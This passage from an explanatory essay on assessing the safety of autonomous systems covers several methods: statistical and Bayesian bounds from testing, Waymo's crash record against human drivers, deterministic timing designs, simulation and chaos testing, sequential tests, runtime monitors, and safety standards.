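With the heavy tail, the developers make about 100 times as many repairs and reduce the failure rate by only 1%. Some real software resembles the right-hand column. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use. They also describe a command and control system whose mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as developers repaired it. That 3.6-fold improvement took almost 12 times as much total testing.

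The example is pessimistic in assuming that every kind of surprise needs its own repair. A robot that stops for anything it can't identify handles thousands of kinds with a single response. Developers can also check which column applies to their system. If *m* kinds of surprise have appeared exactly once in *n* representative trips, *m*/*n* is a standard estimate of the chance that the next trip brings a new kind. With the heavy tail, about 990 kinds would have appeared exactly once in the million trips, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 1,010.

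### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The calculations so far use only the test results. Developers usually know more, such as how carefully they designed the system and how similar systems have performed. In a Bayesian argument, they express that knowledge as a probability and then update it with the test results.

Suppose the developers are 90% sure that the robot's braking software has no fault. If it does have one, they assume that it causes a failure in 1 run out of 1,000. A faultless program passes 1,000 runs with certainty, and a faulty one does so with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. After 1,000 passes, the probability that the software is free of faults is therefore

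0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.96.

If the tests can't trigger the fault, faulty software also passes every time, and the probability stays at 0.9. In practice, developers may not know whether their tests can trigger it:

| Passed runs | Tests can trigger the fault | Even chance that they can | Tests can't trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.961 | 0.929 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
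| Unlimited | 1 | 0.947 | 0.90 |

The value in the middle column stops improving at about 0.947, however many more tests pass. Beyond 5,000 runs, the developers would gain more from checking whether the tests reproduce the right conditions than from running more tests.

This example assumes just two possible failure rates, 0 and 0.001. A full Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to every possible rate, but developers can rarely justify that much detail. When the tests produce few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on those unsupported details. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only beliefs she can justify, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

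Their example begins with an assessor who is 90% confident that a car meets an engineering goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. Call this confidence *θ*, the goal *ε* and the rate she wants to demonstrate *p*. If the car misses its goal, its true rate could be anything higher. The least favourable possibility is a rate just above *p*, because a car only slightly worse than the claim is the hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a death, her confidence that the rate is at most *p* is then at least

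*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

To be 95% confident that the car is as safe as human drivers, she needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If her initial confidence is only 10%, she needs 476 million. No number of miles can support a claim that the car is safer than the engineering goal, because she has stated no belief about how far the car might exceed it.

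A failure can greatly increase the number of miles this method requires. The assessor's stated beliefs allow a car that meets its goal to be almost perfect, and such a car would almost never cause a death. A single death is therefore strong evidence that the car missed its goal. In one example, which tests a stricter bound than the human rate, the method requires 3.9 billion miles after one death, while an ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion.

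The method still relies on strong assumptions:

- The probability of a fatal crash is the same in every mile, and miles are independent of each other.
- The car and its environment don't change, or the assessor can say how confident she is that a change did no harm.
- The assessor can justify her initial confidence.

Zhao and colleagues say that initial confidence could come from simulation, from checks on simple safety subsystems, and from experience with similar products. The last of these gives only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all *n* earlier products met their target, and nothing else is known, the next one has an expected chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of doing so. That chance reaches 0.9 only after eight successes. If the target were one hundredth of the death rate of human driving, confirming each success would have taken billions of miles.

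A safety argument can be too optimistic even when its inputs are cautious. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst case for one measure of safety, such as the expected failure rate, may be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad find that even a deliberately careful analysis can be dangerously optimistic if the log of their safety monitor records only that the monitor made an error, because nobody can then tell needless braking from a missed hazard. When the monitor does brake, it is also hard to tell whether it needed to, because someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

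### Evidence from driverless miles

A driverless fleet in service avoids many of these problems. Every trip is a sample from the real operational profile, so rain, roadworks and double-parked vans appear as often as they actually occur, along with conditions that no developer had listed. There is also no reality gap, because the cars are the system that the safety case describes.

Fleets can also be much larger than Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars. In a mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the 400-year figure silly. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it on the roads in large numbers. Judging a fleet that has already driven for years is a different question. Aviation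 regulators can see that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but they must certify a new type before it has any such record.

The largest published record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
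|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain the difference, because if crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 reaches only about 9, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%. The result also appears stable, since Waymo (2026) had reported a 94% reduction in the same type of crash three months earlier, after 220 million miles.

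Waymo made these calculations itself, but it bases them on crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can check them. The human figures come from police records for the same counties. Waymo adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because people don't report every crash. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters. The human figures cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

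This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same streets. It doesn't validate the tests Waymo ran beforehand. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before releasing it, using a separate safety case rather than this comparison.

### Changed software, new cities and shared causes

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few in each group. The newest release, which passengers will be riding in, has driven only a small part of the total. Waymo has reported driving about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a release with no serious crashes would need three and a half weeks to show a serious-crash rate below that of human drivers. Showing that it was as good as Waymo's overall record would take more than a year.

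A release that made serious crashes three times as frequent could therefore stay in use for some time before anyone noticed, because the fleet would still have only one about every eight weeks, instead of every 23. If the same fault also caused more of the less severe crashes, those would give an earlier warning. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can reduce reliability by any amount, so a long record with the old version does not guarantee any level of reliability in the new one.

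Some researchers use the trend across versions instead. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of records of human drivers taking over from Waymo's software. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend such models for planning but argue against basing safety decisions directly on the trend.

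They also calculated how many more miles an assessor needs after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is just enough for the claim in their earlier example. An assessor who is certain that a second city is no more dangerous needs no further miles there. If she is 99% sure, she needs another 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million needed in the first city because she had a strong belief about the car's safety there, but has only a weaker belief that the second city is at least as safe. The same calculation applies to a new software version.

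Waymo's experience in Atlanta shows how slowly evidence builds up in a new city. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) made no comparison with human drivers there because its cars had driven too few miles. By June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, which Waymo's table shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so cars that crashed at the human rate would still have a 15% chance of having none. The evidence is much stronger for crashes causing any injury, with about 7 against an expected 56. None of these cities has much snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways, so the record offers little direct evidence about driving in snow or on motorways.

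Statistics per mile also rely on crashes being independent, but every car in the fleet runs similar software and may meet the same event at the same time, as happened in Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut. A table of crashes doesn't include blocked traffic unless it leads to a crash.

Suppose an event occurs once every ten years on average and causes 100 serious crashes across the fleet in a single day. If the fleet drives 200 million miles a year, such events add 0.05 serious crashes per million miles in the long run, more than four times the rate observed so far. Yet the chance that five years of operation would include no such event is 61%. For failures like this, *n* in the 3/*n* rule is the number of years, regardless of how many cars are on the road, so five years without such an event support only an upper bound of 0.6 events per year.

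Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. At the American average rate, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles, with about a 20% chance of one or none. Waymo's combined count of crashes with serious injury or death is about three, so no more than about three can have been fatal. That is compatible with a death rate far below the human average or close to it.

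Waymo expects its cars to prevent deaths as well, because they don't speed, drink or look at a phone. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the expectation, but the result depends on the simulation's accuracy, and crashes that human drivers caused can't include kinds that only a computer would cause. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would take about 42 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's second calculation, and less if the fleet keeps growing.

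## Design, testing and monitoring methods that address the variation

Collecting millions of real trips takes years and can begin only after a system is in use. Before release, developers can design some of the variation out of the system, and they can deliberately produce variation in tests and judge the mixed results statistically. After release, they can watch for conditions that the tests missed. Each method deals with only some of the unrecorded factors in *u*.

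### A brake assistant that lost images

AUTOSAR, a consortium that sets software standards for the car industry, has a standard called the Adaptive Platform for cars that need a lot of computing power. It publishes a brake assistant as an example for this platform. In *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019) ran the brake assistant 20 times on two small computers to see how often it lost or mixed up data.

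A camera component sends a video frame about every 50 milliseconds. Four more components receive the frame, find the car's lane, detect vehicles in it and decide whether to brake. Each wakes every 50 milliseconds and processes whatever is in its input buffer, which holds only one item. If two frames arrive between wake-ups, the second overwrites the first. The vehicle detector needs both the image and the lane position, so it can also combine the lane position from one frame with the image from another.

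The error rate averaged 5.60% across runs, ranging from 0.018% to 22.25%. Each run had 100,000 frames, so the best run had about 18 errors and the worst about 22,000. The researchers think the rate depends strongly on the offsets between the components' wake-up times, which depend on when each component started.

If frames reach a component 25 milliseconds before it wakes, give or take 2 milliseconds, they all arrive in time. If the offset is only 1 millisecond, with the same variation, some frames arrive too late, and the next frame may overwrite them. The offset stays much the same for the whole run, so 100,000 frames from one run are a single observation of it. A tester who ran the assistant once for 83 minutes could have recorded almost any rate between the two extremes.

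The researchers then rebuilt the assistant from reactors, components that exchange time-tagged messages and process them in tag order. They used the same waiting rule as Ptides. The vehicle detector now receives an image and a lane position with the same tag, and if either is missing, the program reports an error. The rebuilt assistant ran correctly and deterministically on the same hardware.

Each component has to allow for the longest computing time and message delay. The limits the researchers chose add up to about 75 milliseconds from a frame's arrival to the braking decision, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 2.25 metres in that time. The original version may not have been faster, because a frame could wait almost 50 milliseconds at each component until the next wake-up.

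The guarantee depends on those limits, which were estimates. If a component exceeds its limit, the program reports an error instead of silently losing a frame. The researchers could not control the camera's timing, so the software tags each frame when it arrives. A late frame still delays braking, and fog in front of the lens affects both versions equally.

### How long to wait for a late message

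The same group of researchers developed Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating reactors written in ordinary languages such as C++ or Python. Paladino, Li and Lee (2026), in *Maxwait*, describe how it handles messages from several computers. Before a component processes an event with tag *t*, one of two conditions must hold. Either every input has delivered a message with tag *t* or later, or the component's clock has reached

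*t* + *maxwait*,

where *maxwait* is a limit that the developer sets. If a message with an earlier tag arrives after that, the program calls a fault handler.

The right time limit depends on the application. Paladino and colleagues give the example of an aircraft door that opens by remote command. Opening the door while it is armed inflates the evacuation slide, so a camera system has to confirm that a ramp is outside before the door disarms. If the camera's message is late, the door should wait as long as it takes. A brake can't wait indefinitely, so its developer has to set a short time limit and decide what the car does when data is missing.

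Network delay causes this conflict, which no programming language can remove. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (2023) derives equations for the trade-off. If computers must agree on the order of events, their reaction time grows with the delay between them, and developers can shorten that reaction time only by accepting some disagreement about the order.

Fixing the order need not reduce throughput. *High-Performance Deterministic Concurrency using Lingua Franca* (Menard, Chorlian and colleagues, 2023) compares Lingua Franca with two widely used systems for message-passing programs, Akka and CAF. On a standard set of benchmarks, Lingua Franca was 1.86 times as fast as Akka and 1.42 times as fast as CAF. However, none of the benchmarks used Lingua Franca's timing features, so they provide little evidence of how much waiting for a slow network would reduce throughput.

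### Publishing results at fixed times

Developers can also make computing time appear constant. Under logical execution time (LET), a task reads its inputs at the start of a fixed interval and publishes its result at the end, even if it finishes early. Suppose the delivery robot's planner takes between 30 and 80 milliseconds. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, the motor controller always receives the plan 100 milliseconds after the planner reads its inputs, so this variation no longer affects the robot's movements. *Timetide* (2025) describes an extension that specifies network delays in the same way.

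The cost is a slower reaction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency*, calculated the worst-case reaction time of a robot that locates itself, plans a path and then moves:

| When tasks read and publish data | Worst-case reaction time |
|---|---|
| Standard LET | 4,040 ms |
| Whenever they start and finish | 3,237 ms |
| LET with optimised intervals | 2,725 ms |

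The figures are high because this robot planned a path only once every two seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, it would travel about 6 metres before reacting under standard LET and about 4 metres with optimised intervals. The optimised version was deterministic and faster than letting tasks publish their results whenever they finished, so developers don't always have to give up speed for repeatable timing.

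LET works only if every task finishes within its interval. A developer therefore needs to know the longest time a task can take, which is hard to determine on a processor whose cores share memory.

### Interference between processor cores

Aviation authorities treat timing variation on multi-core processors as a certification problem. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), warns that a program can take much longer when other cores are busy than when it runs alone. It applies to processors with at least two active cores that run software at the three most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels. The circular describes an acceptable way to meet the regulations but is not legally binding, and neither is its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022).

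Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer identifies how programs on different cores can interfere with each other, for example through a shared cache, and verifies that its countermeasures work. If interference remains possible, the manufacturer has to test the affected software on the actual processor, in its final configuration, with all the other software running. Simulating the processor is less likely to reveal errors because the relevant mechanisms are proprietary. A manufacturer may test programs separately if it has verified that no program can use more than its share of time and memory.

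This addresses one of the most common reasons tests miss slow cycles, which is that little else is running on the test machine. But the FAA's guidance doesn't cover moving tasks between cores during operation. Nor does it cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several threads at once, because industry and regulators don't yet know enough about certifying it. The FAA also suggests an independent "safety net" outside the processor that detects failures and contains their effects.

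These design methods all fix the order and timing of steps inside the computer, much as batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions in a language model. They do not reduce variation in the environment, such as wet leaves and pedestrians.

### Running a whole system from one random seed

Developers of systems that run on many computers can generate the variation in a simulator they control. Antithesis, a company that sells tools for this, calls the method deterministic simulation testing. The developers of FoundationDB, a database that runs on many servers, were among the first to use it on a large scale.

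The simulator runs every server in a single program on one computer, with a simulated network, disks and clock. A random seed determines how long each message takes, which server crashes and when. Simulated time can skip idle periods, so a day of operation may take minutes to simulate. If a run fails, a developer reruns it with the same seed and gets the same failure. This method also covers the network between servers, whereas rr and randomised schedulers let developers control the threads of a single program.

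The run is repeatable only if nothing from outside affects it. *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust*, by S2, a company that built such a simulator, lists four requirements. The program must run on one thread, draw all its random numbers from known seeds, never read a real clock and never depend on outside systems for its input or output. One overlooked clock reading can make two runs with the same seed differ. According to *Deterministic simulation testing*, some teams run every seed twice and compare the records to catch such mistakes.

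Random crashes and delays may still take a long time to reach rare parts of the code. FoundationDB's developers therefore marked places in the program where the simulator may do something unusual, a technique they call Buggify. *Testing Distributed Systems w/ Deterministic Simulation*, notes on a 2014 talk about the database, includes an example that shortens a time limit from 900 seconds to 20 in simulation. Another sometimes makes a server send far less data at once than usual. Both changes make the program use its recovery code much more often.

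#### Why the seed has to change

Rerunning a seed provides no new information unless the program has changed. Suppose a bug appears with 1 seed in 10,000. A team that tries 1,000 new seeds every night has a 95% chance of finding it within a month. If the team uses the same 1,000 seeds each night, the chance stays at about 10%.

Rerunning a failing seed helps a developer find the cause of a bug, but a passing rerun is only weak evidence that a repair worked. If the new code draws one random number more or fewer, every later delay and crash in the run changes. The bug may then fail to appear because the run no longer reaches the same situation. A developer can check the repair by recreating that situation directly and by running many new seeds.

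#### Faults that the simulator can't produce

The simulator can produce only the faults that its developers included. If the longest delay it can produce is five minutes, no seed will reveal a failure that needs a delay of ten, as in the simplified version of the AWS outage described earlier. FoundationDB's developers say they have run the equivalent of a trillion processor-hours of simulation, but even that much would not reveal a failure that depends on a missing fault. *Deterministic simulation testing* gives the example of a network card that reorders data in a way the simulated network can't, and adds that FoundationDB's team also tested on real clusters for this reason.

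The simulator can also get the frequency and combination of faults wrong. According to the notes on the 2014 talk, hardware failures are not independent, because disks may come from the same bad batch. Suppose the database keeps three copies of each file, each on its own disk, and each disk has a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If failures are independent, all three disks fail in the same week once in a million weeks. If a shared problem destroys all three in one week out of 1,000, the loss is about 1,000 times as likely. A simulator can easily produce such joint failures if somebody thinks to add them.

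A passed seed is therefore a sample from the simulator's model of the world, which may differ greatly from the operational profile. This is acceptable for finding bugs, and developers deliberately make faults much more common in simulation than in real use. However, the share of seeds that pass can't be used to estimate reliability. Like rr, a simulator that runs everything on one thread also misses failures that need two cores to be active at once.

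Older software may not allow its network and clock to be replaced. Antithesis avoids this problem by running unmodified programs on a deterministic hypervisor, which simulates an entire computer. CNCF's *Autonomous testing of etcd's robustness* (2025) describes its use on etcd, a database that many computing clusters rely on for their configuration. The tool searches for sequences of events and faults that violate stated properties, such as "a watch event is never dropped". The etcd project already tested such properties, but without a deterministic environment. Most public accounts of these tools come from their developers and users, who have an interest in presenting them well, so these accounts are better evidence that the method finds bugs than of how many it misses.

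### Breaking things in a live system

Another approach, often called chaos engineering, is to inject faults into the live system. Netflix popularized it with a program that switched off the company's servers at random. Engineers don't have to model the network, hardware or customer requests, because all of them are real. The test therefore includes behavior the engineers may not know about, such as how a particular network card reorders data.

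Customers may notice faults injected into a live system, so engineers keep the faults mild and limit them to part of the system. A simulator, by contrast, can destroy a whole simulated data centre a thousand times a night. This comparison comes from an episode of SE Radio, a software engineering podcast, with Wilson, a former FoundationDB engineer who co-founded Antithesis. A failure in a live system may also be impossible to repeat, because the same traffic won't return.

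Both methods require somebody to choose which faults to introduce. AWS's customer support service failed when the account system returned invalid data. Switching off the account system, in a simulator or in production, would not have revealed that weakness.

### Stopping a series of runs early

Some tests will keep giving mixed results because the variation comes from sensors, tyres or people. The tester has to set a tolerance and decide how many failures are too many. The tolerance should be based on what is safe. If the robot must stop at least 20 centimetres from a trolley, a run passes at 21 centimetres and fails at 19, however much the distance normally varies. A tester who sets the tolerance wide enough to fit all the observed runs will accept whatever the robot already does, even if it is unsafe.

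Repeating a field test is expensive, so it helps to stop as soon as the results are clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for this purpose in the 1940s. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, and after every run compares how well each rate fits the results so far.

Suppose the robot's developers would accept a stop that is too close in 1% of runs and want to reject software that does it in 10%. After *n* runs with *k* failures, the results are

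*R* = (0.10/0.01)^*k* × (0.90/0.99)^(*n*−*k*) = 10^*k* × (10/11)^(*n*−*k*)

times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Each failure multiplies *R* by 10, and each pass reduces it by about 9%. To limit both kinds of wrong decision to about 5%, the developers reject the software when *R* reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accept it when *R* falls to 1/19. Otherwise they continue:

| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure came by | Accept after |
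|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31 passes |
| 1 | – | 56 passes |
| 2 | Run 19 | 80 passes |
| 3 | Run 44 | 104 passes |

If the robot stops too close on its 5th and 12th runs, the developers can reject the software after 12 runs. If only the 5th run fails, they continue testing and accept the software after run 57.

A fixed-length test that allows up to two failures needs 61 runs to keep both error rates below 5%. The sequential test averages about 40 runs if the failure rate is 1% and about 24 if it is 10%. A single sequential test can still take more than 61 runs, especially when the true failure rate lies between these two rates.

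The developers have to choose the rates and the stopping rule before they start. Someone who applies an ordinary significance test after each run, and stops as soon as the result looks good, will accept bad software much more often than the stated 5%. Like the bounds from a clean record, the result assumes independent runs and applies only to the conditions on the test day.

### Monitors and safe fallbacks

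After release, a runtime monitor can check a simple condition while the system operates, such as the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle. The monitor can react to a failed condition without identifying the cause, so it can treat a race condition, a bit flip or a slippery pavement in the same way, provided that the effect shows up in what it measures.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples from a 2024 research workshop. In one, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps debris in space, for example on avoiding collisions, and checked the arm in simulation and on a physical testbed. Monitors could detect faults that the researchers had injected. Some requirements appeared satisfied in simulation but exceeded what the physical hardware could do.

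Detecting injected faults is weaker evidence than detecting unexpected failures in service, because someone has already anticipated the injected faults. A monitor that uses the same sensor data as the system can also repeat the system's errors, so a monitor for the wall-following drone described earlier would have needed its own distance sensor.

An alarm helps only if the system can respond safely. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but not in the middle of a road. Another team at the workshop studied drones that inspect mines, where GPS is unavailable and the signal may fail. Their drone retraces its path and lands. The team had to show that this response was also safe, because the drone could hit the mine's walls or start a fire on the way back.

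A fallback that works for one machine can fail when a whole fleet uses it at once, as happened when Waymo's cars requested human confirmation during the San Francisco power cut.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs that differ from the data used to develop a system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector to explain where such inputs come from. A car built for Europe may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operational design domain. It may also encounter a European sign so rare that the training data contained only a few examples, or one that was in the data but the model failed to learn. Both European signs are inside the domain, so checking the car's location would not reveal the problem.

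A detector of this kind can flag night-time images if developers trained the system only on daytime ones, or images from a camera that has gone out of focus. It won't detect faults that occur while the images still resemble the training data, such as two messages in the wrong order.

False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If the robot's camera takes ten images a second and the detector wrongly raises an alarm for 1 ordinary image in 1,000, there will be 36 false alarms an hour. If only 1 image in 100,000 contains something that needs an alarm, and the detector catches nearly all of these, only about 1% of alarms are real. A robot that stopped for every alarm would be useless, and its supervisors would soon stop paying attention.

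The developers could require alarms from three consecutive images before the robot reacts. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a shadow that confuses the detector once will probably confuse it again. The rule would therefore prevent fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, in which case almost none would remain. It also delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which the robot travels 30 centimetres. Slowing down at the first alarm and stopping at the third might be a reasonable compromise.

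### Releasing in stages and updating the safety case

Developers can limit the harm from an undetected fault by installing a new version on a few machines first. Suppose the operator of 1,000 delivery robots, each making 20 trips a day, installs the new version on 10 of them for a week. A fault that causes a failure on 1 trip in 10,000 has a 13% chance of appearing in those robots' 1,400 trips. If the operator then extends the release to 100 robots for another week, the fault has a 75% chance of appearing in their 14,000 trips. If the operator instead installed the new version on all 1,000 robots at once, the fault would cause about two failures a day across the fleet.

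A trial release tests software under real conditions, but only those that occur during the trial. A trial in July won't show how the robots handle snow, and ten robots are too few to overload the help desk. A memory leak that takes two months to fill the memory would also go undetected in a shorter trial.

Operators should update the safety case with whatever they learn. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking the safety case's claims to runtime monitors. If a monitor finds that an assumption no longer holds, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened. After the system changes, engineers list the affected claims and decide which evidence to produce again, considering its cost and importance to safety.

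Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before release, and demonstrated it on an illustrative inspection robot for a nuclear store. This part automatically regenerates parts of the safety argument when a verification result changes. The monitoring has not been tested in service. When a claim is reopened, people, not software, must also decide whether the robots may keep driving while engineers look for new evidence.

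### What standards and regulations require

Several documents set out what a developer of an autonomous system should do before and after release. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating the safety case of an autonomous product. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any fault, for example because a sensor performs poorly in rain. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's control. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, offer a method for building a safety case, developed at the University of York:

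| | Representative testing | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Argue that the evidence covers the operational design domain | Track safety indicators and use them to check the safety case |
| ISO 21448 | Test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones | Look for new hazards during operation |
| SACE | Define the operating domain and scenarios, then justify the choice of tests | Outside its scope |
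| UN Regulation No. 157 | Pass track and road tests and an audit of the manufacturer's processes | Monitor incidents and report critical ones to the authorities |

The UN regulation is legally binding in countries that apply it, while the other three are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The UN has also drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving, which combines a safety case with an audit, tests and reports from vehicles in service.

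SACE has the most recent revision, version 1.1 from July 2026, which changed the part on verification. SACE covers only work done before deployment, although its top-level claim is that the system is safe throughout its life, so a developer needs other guidance for the years in service. It does require the developer to show that the system recognises when it is leaving its intended conditions, handles the transition safely and follows a strategy that keeps the risk low outside them.

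SACE also covers one autonomous system at a time and does not explicitly address several working together. A developer who followed it for a single delivery robot could still miss a failure like Waymo's backlog.

UL 4600 and ISO 21448 don't set a general number of miles or test runs as sufficient. A fixed number would be easy to check but would mean little unless the assessor knew how closely the tests matched the conditions of use. The developer therefore has to justify the number, and an assessor has to judge the justification. An assessor of the brake assistant, for example, would need to ask how often the testers had restarted it, as well as how many frames it had processed.
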